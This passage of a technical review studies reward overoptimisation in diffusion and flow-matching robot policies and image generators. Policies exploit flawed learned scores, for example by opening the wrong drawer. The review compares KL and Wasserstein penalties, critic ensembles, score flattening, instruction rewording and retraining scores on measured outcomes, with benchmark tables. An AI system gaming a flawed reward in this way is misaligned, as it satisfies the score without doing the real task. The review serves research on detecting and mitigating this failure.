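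$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial a_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top}\bigl(\nabla_a\log\pi_\theta(a_\theta\mid s)-\nabla_a\log\pi_0(a_\theta\mid s)\bigr)\right]$$

In practice, the program adds noise to the action before evaluating both models. Unlike the imitation loss, this penalty is computed on the actions the policy produces, so it rises sharply when one of them is rare in the data.

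The clearest sign that staying close to demonstrated behaviour protects a robot comes from the furniture test by Ren and colleagues, although that test used a Gaussian policy, not a diffusion model. An imitation penalty lowered success in simulation but prevented the jittery movements, unlike those in the data, that failed on hardware.

### A KL penalty on the starting noise

Ki and colleagues ran the most useful sweep of penalty strength for a diffusion model used in control. Their method, Prior Guidance, freezes a diffusion planner trained by imitation and changes only its starting noise. A small network takes the current state and outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each noise coordinate. Training raises the critic's value estimate for the resulting plan and penalises the noise distribution's distance from the usual standard Gaussian.

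The penalty is easy to compute because both noise distributions are Gaussian:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathcal N(0,I)\,\|\,p_\psi\bigr)=\sum_i\left[\log\sigma_i+\frac{1+\mu_i^2}{2\sigma_i^2}-\frac12\right]$$

If each starting noise leads to its own plan, this equals the KL divergence between the distributions of finished plans, because the denoiser stretches or compresses both distributions by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that a sampler with few steps doesn't quite meet this condition.

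This penalty reverses the usual order of the two distributions, which strongly discourages collapse onto one noise value. With $\mu_i=0$, narrowing a coordinate to $\sigma_i=0.1$ adds 47 nats to the penalty, compared with 1.8 nats in the usual order. The order made little difference to average scores except in Maze2D, where the reversed order scored 164.6 and the usual order 157.7.

The table compares achieved D4RL scores at different penalty strengths with the score from a single unguided plan, using the same planner design.

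| Dataset | Unguided plan | Weakest penalty tested | Best penalty | Strongest penalty tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 47.2 | 93.5 | 97.5 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 82.3 | 8.2 | 95.2 | 92.8 |
| Kitchen, partial | 53.4 | 67.8 | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| AntMaze, medium "play" | 66.6 | 47.0 | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| AntMaze, large "diverse" | 78.8 | 21.8 | 76.0 | 68.5 |

With the weakest penalty, optimisation lowered three of the five scores below the unguided planner's. This would be expected if the planner had found plans that the critic overrates. Because the sweep gives only achieved returns, it can't rule out other causes, such as errors in the extra network that Ki and colleagues train to predict a plan's value directly from its noise.

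On the hopping task, too strong a penalty removed almost all the improvement. The best coefficient ranged from 0.001 to 50 across the full set of tasks, partly because the tasks have different reward scales. A designer without a simulator would have no reliable way to choose the coefficient.

Prior Guidance also avoids the drop in performance that can occur when a planner chooses the best of too many plans. When Ki and colleagues reimplemented one such planner, increasing the number of candidates from 50 to 500 lowered its average score from 74.8 to 67.2 in Kitchen and from 79.9 to 75.0 in AntMaze. Prior Guidance scored 81.3 in Kitchen and 83.4 in AntMaze with one plan. With 50 candidates, however, the original planner scored higher in Kitchen, at 83.8, and almost the same in AntMaze, at 83.2.

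For off-data samples, KL penalties seem to have similar effects in control and image generation. In both settings, a moderate penalty prevents some damage, but an excessive one prevents improvement.

### Steering the noise without a penalty

Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that a frozen denoiser makes an explicit penalty unnecessary. Their version of noise-space steering, diffusion steering via reinforcement learning, treats the denoiser as part of the robot's environment, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy that chooses the starting noise.

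Their more efficient version uses two critics:

1. An action critic learns the value of actions from recorded or newly collected experience.
2. A noise critic learns to predict the value that the action critic gives to the action produced by each starting noise.
3. The steering policy learns to choose noise with a high predicted value.

Different starting noises often produce nearly the same action, so the noise critic can learn the value of noise the robot has never used. This roughly halved the experience needed on one simulated manipulation task.

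Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the method offline on ten tasks from OGBench, a collection of simulated locomotion and manipulation problems. These are some of the scores, with averages over all ten tasks:

| Task | Imitation only | Selection (IDQL) | Flow Q-learning | Noise-space steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | 0 | 0 | **80** | 40 |
| Two cubes | 0 | 16 | 36 | **53** |
| Scene with several objects | 0 | 33 | 76 | **88** |
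| 3×3 puzzle | 0 | 0 | **16** | 0 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 0 | 26 | 11 | **37** |
| Average of all ten | 0.3 | 17.2 | **38.5** | 38.3 |

The policy could evidently still improve a lot with the denoiser frozen. On average, steering did as well as flow Q-learning, which trains a new policy and penalises its distance from an imitation policy. But results varied considerably between tasks, and steering scored zero on two of the ten.

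The method also worked on a physical robot with the flow-matching policy π0. Success at turning on a toaster rose from 5 to 18 out of 20 attempts after 80 training episodes, and success at putting a spoon on a plate rose from 15 to 19 after 65. These experiments show that steering learns quickly, but they used yes-or-no task rewards, so they don't test whether steering keeps the policy from exploiting errors in a learned score.

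The argument for safety is that the denoiser has learned to produce only familiar actions, so any noise should lead to one. This is plausible for noise that a standard Gaussian would normally produce, but less so for extreme noise, which neither the denoiser nor the noise critic is trained on. Unless the program limits the noise's size, the steering policy could learn to choose extreme noise if the noise critic assigns it too high a value. The policy can also reach unfamiliar states by choosing a long series of familiar actions.

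Freezing the denoiser also limits what the policy can learn. Wagenmaker and colleagues warn that a policy trained on very narrow demonstrations may offer too few alternatives to steer between. On one simulated task, demonstrations from inexperienced operators slowed learning at first, but the policy soon caught up with policies trained on better data.

### Why familiar mistakes survive

The drawer task shows why neither a KL penalty nor a frozen denoiser removes a mistake that the imitation policy already makes. If a new policy differs from the imitation policy only in how often it produces each outcome, then always producing an outcome that had probability $p$ gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ nats. The imitation policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, so always opening the correct drawer would give a divergence of 1.8 nats. Always making the wrong-object failure would give 2.0 nats, while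 always making a strange movement that appeared once in a million attempts would give 13.8.

The penalty therefore strongly discourages the strange movement but barely distinguishes between the two drawers. Increasing it slows the growth of both success and wrong-object failures. In the earlier worked example, success peaked at 50% with $\beta=0.125$, but 45% of attempts were wrong-object failures. With a stronger penalty ($\beta=0.5$), wrong-object failures fell to 23%, but success also fell to 29%.

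Luo and colleagues saw a more extreme failure in their noise-selector runs, where success collapsed even though the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences. Restricting the search to starting noise does not prevent a mistake that some of that noise already produces.

GARDO's selective penalty would probably not solve this either. If a developer used RoboReward to check Robometer's scores in the drawer task, the two sets of scores would often agree, because both models tend to overrate opening the wrong drawer. Even when the scores disagreed, the penalty would pull the policy back towards a reference policy that opens the wrong drawer fairly often.

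A better reference policy would make the penalty more useful. If developers removed wrong-object demonstrations before imitation training, and the resulting policy almost never made the mistake, the KL penalty for bringing it back during reward training would be large. In the stacking experiment, half the demonstrations showed the robot stacking the decoy, so filtering them would have been an obvious first step. Filtering wouldn't help with mistakes caused by poor imitation.

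### Wasserstein penalties

KL divergence depends on how rare a behaviour was, whereas Wasserstein distance depends on how far samples have to move. To penalise Wasserstein distance in flow-matching models, Fan and colleagues add a second term to reward-weighted training:

$$\mathbb E\left[w(x)\,\|v_\theta-u\|^2+\alpha\,\|v_\theta-v_0\|^2\right]$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the model's velocity, $u$ is the velocity that leads to the training sample $x$, and $v_0$ is the original model's velocity. The second term takes little compute because it only compares the outputs of two networks.

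The term limits the Wasserstein-2 distance $W_2$ through the bound

$$W_2^2\le e^{2L}\int_0^1\mathbb E\,\|v_\theta-v_0\|^2\,dt$$

where $L$ measures how sharply the velocity can change between nearby samples. With $L=3$, the factor $e^{2L}$ is about 400, so a small velocity difference doesn't necessarily guarantee a small change in the finished samples.

Fan and colleagues tested the penalty on three image tasks. A model trained to draw only even digits produced little variety without the penalty, but much more with $\alpha=0.8$, and lost little reward. In an image-compression task, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 kept the model closer to the original and lowered its reward. In the third task, they tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on a CLIP score with three weighting methods. Each method led the model to produce nearly identical pictures without the penalty, and adding it restored variety.

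This is good evidence against mode collapse but weaker evidence about reward hacking, because the main measurements were reward, variety and distance from the original model. None of the tests involved control. The penalty would be easy to add to a flow-matching robot policy, since it needs only the velocities that the policy already computes.

The difference between the two distances could matter more for robots than for pictures. If the reference policy places its gripper with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, and training shifts the average position by 1 mm, the Wasserstein distance is only 1 mm but the KL divergence is 50 nats. A Wasserstein penalty may therefore permit small, jittery movements that exploit a simulator, which a KL penalty would strongly discourage. The Wasserstein penalty could still prevent large, unfamiliar movements, but it wouldn't reliably prevent a familiar mistake,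 especially if the wrong object is close to the right one.

### Neuron resets and early stopping

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the cross-reward test for image models, found a less direct way to reduce overoptimisation. Their method, TDPO-R, trains a small critic to predict the final image score from partly denoised images. The method resets the weights of the critic's active neurons, those that respond to the current inputs, at regular intervals.

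They tested several kinds of reset while training on the aesthetic score and checking with ImageReward:

| Neurons reset | Effect on overoptimisation |
|---|---|
| Active neurons in the critic | Less |
| Dormant neurons in the critic | More |
| All neurons in the critic | More, but not as much as resetting only dormant ones |
| Dormant neurons in the image model | No clear difference |

Resetting active neurons in the critic also worked better than KL regularisation in this test, but resetting them in the image model made it forget what it had learned. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critic's active neurons overfit to early training, while its dormant ones act as a form of regularisation.

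The explanation is uncertain because the image model optimises the score, not the critic's prediction of it. The method subtracts that prediction from the score before each update. The prediction depends only on the current noisy sample, so subtracting it doesn't change the average direction of the update, as with the value estimate in DPPO. Resets may therefore help by changing how noisy or fast the training is, without correcting the scorer.

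Zhang and colleagues tested resets only on images. DPPO would be a natural place to try them in control because its value estimate has a similar role. Diffusion Q-learning is a poorer match because its critic supplies the score itself, so resetting it would temporarily remove useful information. With either method, resets wouldn't give a frozen visual reward model any new information about which drawer is correct.

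Early stopping is simpler. Damage grew late in training for both the image model of Ba and colleagues and the robot policies that Yin and colleagues trained in a world model, so stopping sooner should help both. Zhang and colleagues note that DDPO and AlignProp rely on early stopping, but that someone has to inspect the images to decide when to stop, which becomes impractical in large experiments. Robot developers similarly need to check the true outcome, for example by running trials on real robots.

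In theory, stopping early has much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, so it doesn't remove familiar mistakes either. In the drawer training, wrong-object failures were already rising at the first checkpoint, and a developer who watched only the success rate would have had no reason to stop.

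## Experiments that correct the score

Penalties and early stopping limit how far a policy follows a faulty score, but they don't make the score more accurate. Developers can instead try to improve the score itself by combining several models, adding a second score for defects that the first one misses, smoothing out narrow peaks, rewording the instruction given to a visual reward model, or retraining the score on measured outcomes.

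### Taking a low estimate over several critics

Critics that start from different random weights tend to agree about actions that are common in the data and disagree about unfamiliar ones. A pessimistic method treats disagreement as a warning. It trains $M$ critics, known as an ensemble, and optimises a low estimate instead of a single prediction:

$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a)=\operatorname{mean}_m Q_m(s,a)-\lambda\,\operatorname{std}_m Q_m(s,a)$$

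The number $\lambda$ sets how pessimistic the estimate is. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a diffusion policy this way with 64 critics and $\lambda=4$. With these settings, the estimate is almost always below the lowest of the 64 critics' predictions if those predictions are roughly normally distributed.

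Each critic trains on its own target without pessimism, and only the policy update uses the low estimate. The policy therefore avoids actions that the critics disagree about, so those actions rarely enter the critics' targets, which interrupts the overestimation loop.

The table gives achieved scores in AntMaze for three ensemble sizes.

| AntMaze dataset | 2 critics | 4 critics | 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
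| Medium maze, "play" | 84.0 | 87.2 | 91.4 |
| Medium maze, "diverse" | 71.8 | 87.2 | 91.6 |
| Large maze, "play" | 54.2 | 52.4 | 81.2 |
| Large maze, "diverse" | 43.2 | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Average | 63.3 | 74.0 | 85.2 |

No run used a single critic. The nearest comparison is Diffusion Q-learning, which takes the lower of two critics' predictions and averages 64.6 on the same datasets.

Zhang and colleagues also added an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its actions. With 64 critics but no bonus, the average was 81.5, so most of the improvement came from the larger ensemble. An older method with an ensemble but no diffusion policy averaged 80.6, so the benefit isn't specific to diffusion.

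The gains were smaller in locomotion, where the method averaged 89.9 and Diffusion Q-learning averaged 88.0. On the medium-expert HalfCheetah data the method did worse, scoring 90.3 against 96.8. Training 64 critics instead of two took about 16% longer but didn't slow the finished policy.

In AntMaze, Diffusion Q-learning's return fell as training went on, while the ensemble method's return stayed much steadier. This is consistent with pessimism stopping the policy from exploiting its critic, but the curves don't include the critics' predictions, so unstable training could also explain the result.

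### When the members share a mistake

Suppose every critic makes the same error $b$ on an action, plus an individual error with standard deviation $\sigma$. With many critics the individual errors average out, and the low estimate is wrong by about

$$b-\lambda\sigma$$

Pessimism therefore removes the overestimate only if the critics' estimates differ enough. Critics trained on the same misleading data can all be wrong by a similar amount, which makes $\sigma$ close to zero.

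Visual reward models can share mistakes too. In the drawer task, Luo and colleagues report these average scores for the imitation policy's attempts:

| Reward model | Wrong-object failures | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 |

They didn't train on a combination of the two, but the averages are enough to predict what weak optimisation would do. Both models score wrong-object failures above the average attempt, so any weighted average of them does too. Taking the lower of the two scores for each attempt doesn't help either. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so the lower one is at least their sum minus 1:

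$$\mathbb E[\min\mid\text{wrong object}]\ge0.61+0.95-1=0.56,\qquad \mathbb E[\min]\le0.32$$

Under the reweighting formula, wrong-object failures would still become more common. A larger penalty for disagreement would increase them slightly further, because the two models differ by at least 0.47 on the average attempt and by at most 0.44 on wrong-object failures. Rescaling RoboReward's generally high scores could change these last two results, but not the result for weighted averages.

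When Hong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image generator, GPT-4o's realism rating fell when either HPS or the object detector was the only reward, but rose from 0.547 to 0.570 when the two were combined. The scorers' different biases partly cancelled, but neither scorer penalises malformed objects, and these remained.

*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) checks for disagreement within a single robot reward model. The model makes a forward and a backward estimate of task progress, and the method gives the reward less weight when the two differ by a large fraction of their mean. The estimates tend to diverge in unfamiliar scenes. If the robot opened the wrong drawer, however, they would probably still agree, because a drawer sliding open is a familiar sight.

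### Adding a score for what the others miss

To detect malformed objects, Hong and colleagues built an artefact reward. They ask a general vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and compare the probabilities of its two possible answers:

$$r_{\text{artefact}}=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

A program improves the question while the model's weights stay fixed. It collects labelled images that the model misjudges with the current question, has a language model explain the errors and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that produce the best match with the labels. This took only about 200 labelled images. The finished reward was 80% accurate on the pairs of clean and defective images, compared with 68% for the best existing scorer.

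These are GPT-4o's ratings of the 7-billion-parameter model after training with and without the artefact reward:

| Main reward | Realism, without → with | Aesthetics, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Object detector | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| Language-model judge | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and detector | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |

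Realism rose in every case, and with HPS it went from below the original model's rating to well above it. The fall in aesthetics partly reflects less exaggerated colour. However, the artefact reward is also a frozen learned score. It gave the defective image the higher score in 39 of 202 pairs, so a generator trained against it for long enough might learn to exploit those errors.

The success verifier for the drawer task is the nearest robot equivalent of an artefact reward, since it is also a small addition built from a few hundred labels. But an artefact reward has to be used with another reward because it doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt. The verifier covers the whole task and made Robometer redundant.

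*RARM* (2026) takes another approach to false successes on robots. It compares an attempt with one successful demonstration and rewards only forward progress that it can confidently match to that demonstration. In simulation and on real robots, it outperformed rewards from vision-language models and rewards based on raw similarity. Because a demonstration shows which drawer to open, this could plausibly help with wrong-object failures if the comparison can distinguish between similar drawers.

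### Flattening narrow peaks

Some scores have narrow peaks, where a tiny change to the pixels raises the score a lot without improving the picture. Kim and Sim replace the score of an image $x$ with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood around it:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}r(x+\delta)\approx r\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

The approximation takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Peaks narrower than the neighbourhood disappear, and broad ones barely change. Before computing each update, the full method also perturbs the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the score, but it does not require retraining the scorer.

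They added flattening to several direct-backpropagation methods that tune Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2. These results are from DrawBench:

| Method | HPS (optimised) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 → 26.67 | 20.96 → 21.12 | −0.062 → 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 → 29.59 | 20.98 → 21.51 | −0.033 → 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 → 31.67 | 21.57 → 21.70 | 0.536 → 0.671 |

Both held-out scores rose with all three methods, but so did the optimised score. If flattening only prevented exploitation, we would expect the optimised score to fall or stay about the same. Flattening evidently also improves the optimisation, so not all of the gain comes from less reward hacking.

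Kim and Sim also found that PickScore was lower when the reward was sharper, with a correlation of −0.80 over one training run. Many things change together during a run, so this is only weak evidence that sharpness lowers PickScore.

One could apply the same idea to a critic by taking the lowest value over nearby actions, $\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}Q(s,a+\delta)$. An action that the critic rates highly only at one exact joint position would then lose its advantage. TD3, a common algorithm for policies that aren't diffusion models, does a milder version of this by adding a little random noise to the next action in the critic's target, so that neighbouring actions get similar values. The motor noise that Ren and colleagues added to their furniture task smoothed a simulator reward in a similar way, since a movement earned reward reliably only if it worked when the motors were slightly off.

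Flattening is harder to apply to a visual reward model that scores a finished attempt, because there is no simple gradient from the camera images back to the actions. It also wouldn't fix the drawer problem, because the wrong drawer is open by several centimetres and a small change to the image can't hide that.

### Rewording the instruction

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case of overoptimisation against a visual reward model. The policies, trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms IBRL and RLPD, aren't diffusion models. A simulated robot arm had to assemble a nut, and the only reward was a vision-language model's yes-or-no judgement of success. Over five training runs the reward rose, but the robot never completed the task. The vision-language model often reported success too early, for instance when the robot had only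 picked up the nut.

Their repair, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training begins:

1. A person marks the moments of success in 3 to 10 demonstrations.
2. A program cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive frames.
3. The reward model judges each clip, and a second vision-language model uses its mistakes to propose a better instruction.
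4. The program keeps the new instruction if it increases the true-negative rate plus 0.01 times the true-positive rate.

This objective strongly favours avoiding false successes. An instruction that makes the model answer "no" every time scores 1.00, and a perfect instruction scores only 1.01. A search that reaches the "always no" solution rarely escapes it, so Gumbsch and colleagues run the search ten times and keep the best result.

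On a task where the robot puts a can in a bin, the new instruction cut the false positive rate from 26.1% to 0%, but it also cut the true positive rate from 100% to 68.8%. These rates come from the same demonstrations that the program used to find the instruction.

It may seem odd that this helps. Suppose the errors had nothing to do with the robot's behaviour. With a false-positive rate $f$, a true-positive rate $t$ and a true success rate $p$, the average reward would be

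$$f+(t-f)\,p$$

A rise in $p$ would then increase the reward by 0.74 times that rise with the old instruction and 0.69 times with the new one, so the new instruction would make the reward slightly less informative. But the policies learned better with the new instruction, so the false positives must have been concentrated on particular behaviours, such as lifting the can, which a policy can learn to repeat.

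Across four other simulated tasks, Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40% compared with unguided vision-language rewards. When a physical arm learned to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to the rate with a hand-defined success criterion.

The demonstrations all succeed, so the clips contain unfinished attempts but no attempts with the wrong object. Some of the new instructions also fit the model's mistakes. One calls a blue stick red, and that wording might stop working under different lighting. Rewording looks less promising for the two drawers, because Robometer scored opening the middle drawer higher even when the instruction named the top one.

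### Contradictory scores for the same attempt

The effect of an instruction's wording on the score is large enough to measure separately. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) scored 2,390 recorded robot attempts under 21,673 paraphrased instructions, without training a policy. Three language models checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. In a sample of 210 paraphrases, they rejected 24 of the 25 that people had rejected.

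Reward models score each attempt from 1 to 5. An attempt has contradictory scores if it gets a 1 or 2 under one paraphrase and a 4 or 5 under another. The table covers paraphrases that turn a description of an action into a description of a goal, or the reverse. The last column gives the true progress, from 1 to 5, of the attempts each model selected in a best-of-20 test.

| Reward model | Attempts with contradictory scores | True progress of selected attempts |
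|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30% | 3.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 3.98 |
| RoboReward-8B | 11% | 3.96 |
| RoboReward-4B | 9% | 3.89 |
| Random choice | – | 3.16 |
| Best possible choice | – | 4.56 |

Across 11 models, the contradiction rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the shortfall from the best choice. This doesn't show that sensitivity to wording causes bad selections, because a generally unreliable model would do badly on both measures. Larger models weren't consistently more stable, and neither were models that reasoned before answering.

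Averaging the scores over several paraphrases reduced both contradictions and errors. Jeung and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a penalty on the variance of its scores across paraphrases, and its contradiction rate fell from 20.0% to 5.7%. The training also used labels of true progress. These labels probably account for much of the improvement, since RoboReward-4B, which was trained on such labels without the penalty, had a contradiction rate of 8.6%.

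Like any other ensemble, averaging over paraphrases does not remove errors that all the scores share. RoboReward-8B is among the most stable models in the table, yet training on it made the drawer robot open the wrong drawer more often. Developers also usually train with one fixed instruction, so the policy may never encounter the contradictions between paraphrases, and the score it trains on may be consistently wrong.

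### Correcting the score with new outcomes

A frozen score has the same errors throughout training, while the policy produces more and more of the behaviour that the score overrates. The alternative is to run the partly trained policy, measure the outcomes, retrain the score on them and then continue training the policy.

Labels from the optimised policy are much more informative than labels from the reference policy, because optimisation makes the score's worst errors more frequent. In the earlier worked example, a sample of 50 attempts by the reference policy would contain about two of the most overrated wrong-object failures. After optimisation at $\beta=0.1$, a sample of the same size would contain about 19. A developer can label these attempts and use the labels to correct the score.

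However, the new labels have to measure the true outcome. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests agents based on TD3, not diffusion policies, that learn a reward model during pretraining and then freeze it while the policy and critic keep training. Freezing the model was enough when the pretraining data already captured the true reward. In the Absent Supervisor environment, where the data did not, freezing led to reward hacking and collapse. Updating the reward model on the observed proxy reward would not have helped, because the model would have learned to predict the bonus for hacking.

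A corrected score may still fail under more optimisation than was used to correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repaired faulty rewards for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response, then trained new policies on the repaired rewards. The new policies were near-optimal in all three, but in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used.

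The nearest evidence for diffusion policies comes from the drawer verifier. Of its 384 labelled attempts, 288 came from earlier policies, including some that Luo and colleagues had optimised against Robometer and against earlier versions of the combined reward. The verifier had therefore learned from the results of reward hacking, although Luo and colleagues froze it before the final runs. Of the 256 attempts it scored highest, 254 were successes, compared with 100 of the 256 that Robometer scored highest.

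This doesn't isolate the value of updating. A direct test would train one verifier on 384 attempts by the reference policy and another on the same number from successive optimised policies, then optimise a diffusion policy against each. In the closest existing comparison, Jiang and colleagues refreshed a world model with recent attempts by the improved policy, and the model benefited, but the policy wasn't a diffusion model.

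Control has a practical advantage over image generation here, because a simulator can label outcomes automatically and a person can often judge a robot's success from a video. These are the labelling costs of the remedies above, along with the check before training:

| Remedy | What people or a simulator must label |
|---|---|
| Artefact reward for images | About 200 images |
| Rewording the instruction | Moments of success in 3 to 10 demonstrations |
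| Check before training | 120 to 512 attempts |
| Drawer verifier | 384 attempts |
| Stacking verifier | 456 or 2,536 attempts |
| Labelling every attempt in one training run | 5,040 attempts |

The check also appears to work with real camera images. When Luo and colleagues scored 120 videos of the untuned policy on the physical robot, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall.

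If a sensor can measure success in every attempt, developers can use that measurement as the reward and don't need a learned score. Correcting a learned score is most useful when each measurement takes some human effort. At ten seconds per video, for example, labelling 384 attempts takes about an hour, while labelling all 5,040 in a training run takes 14 hours.
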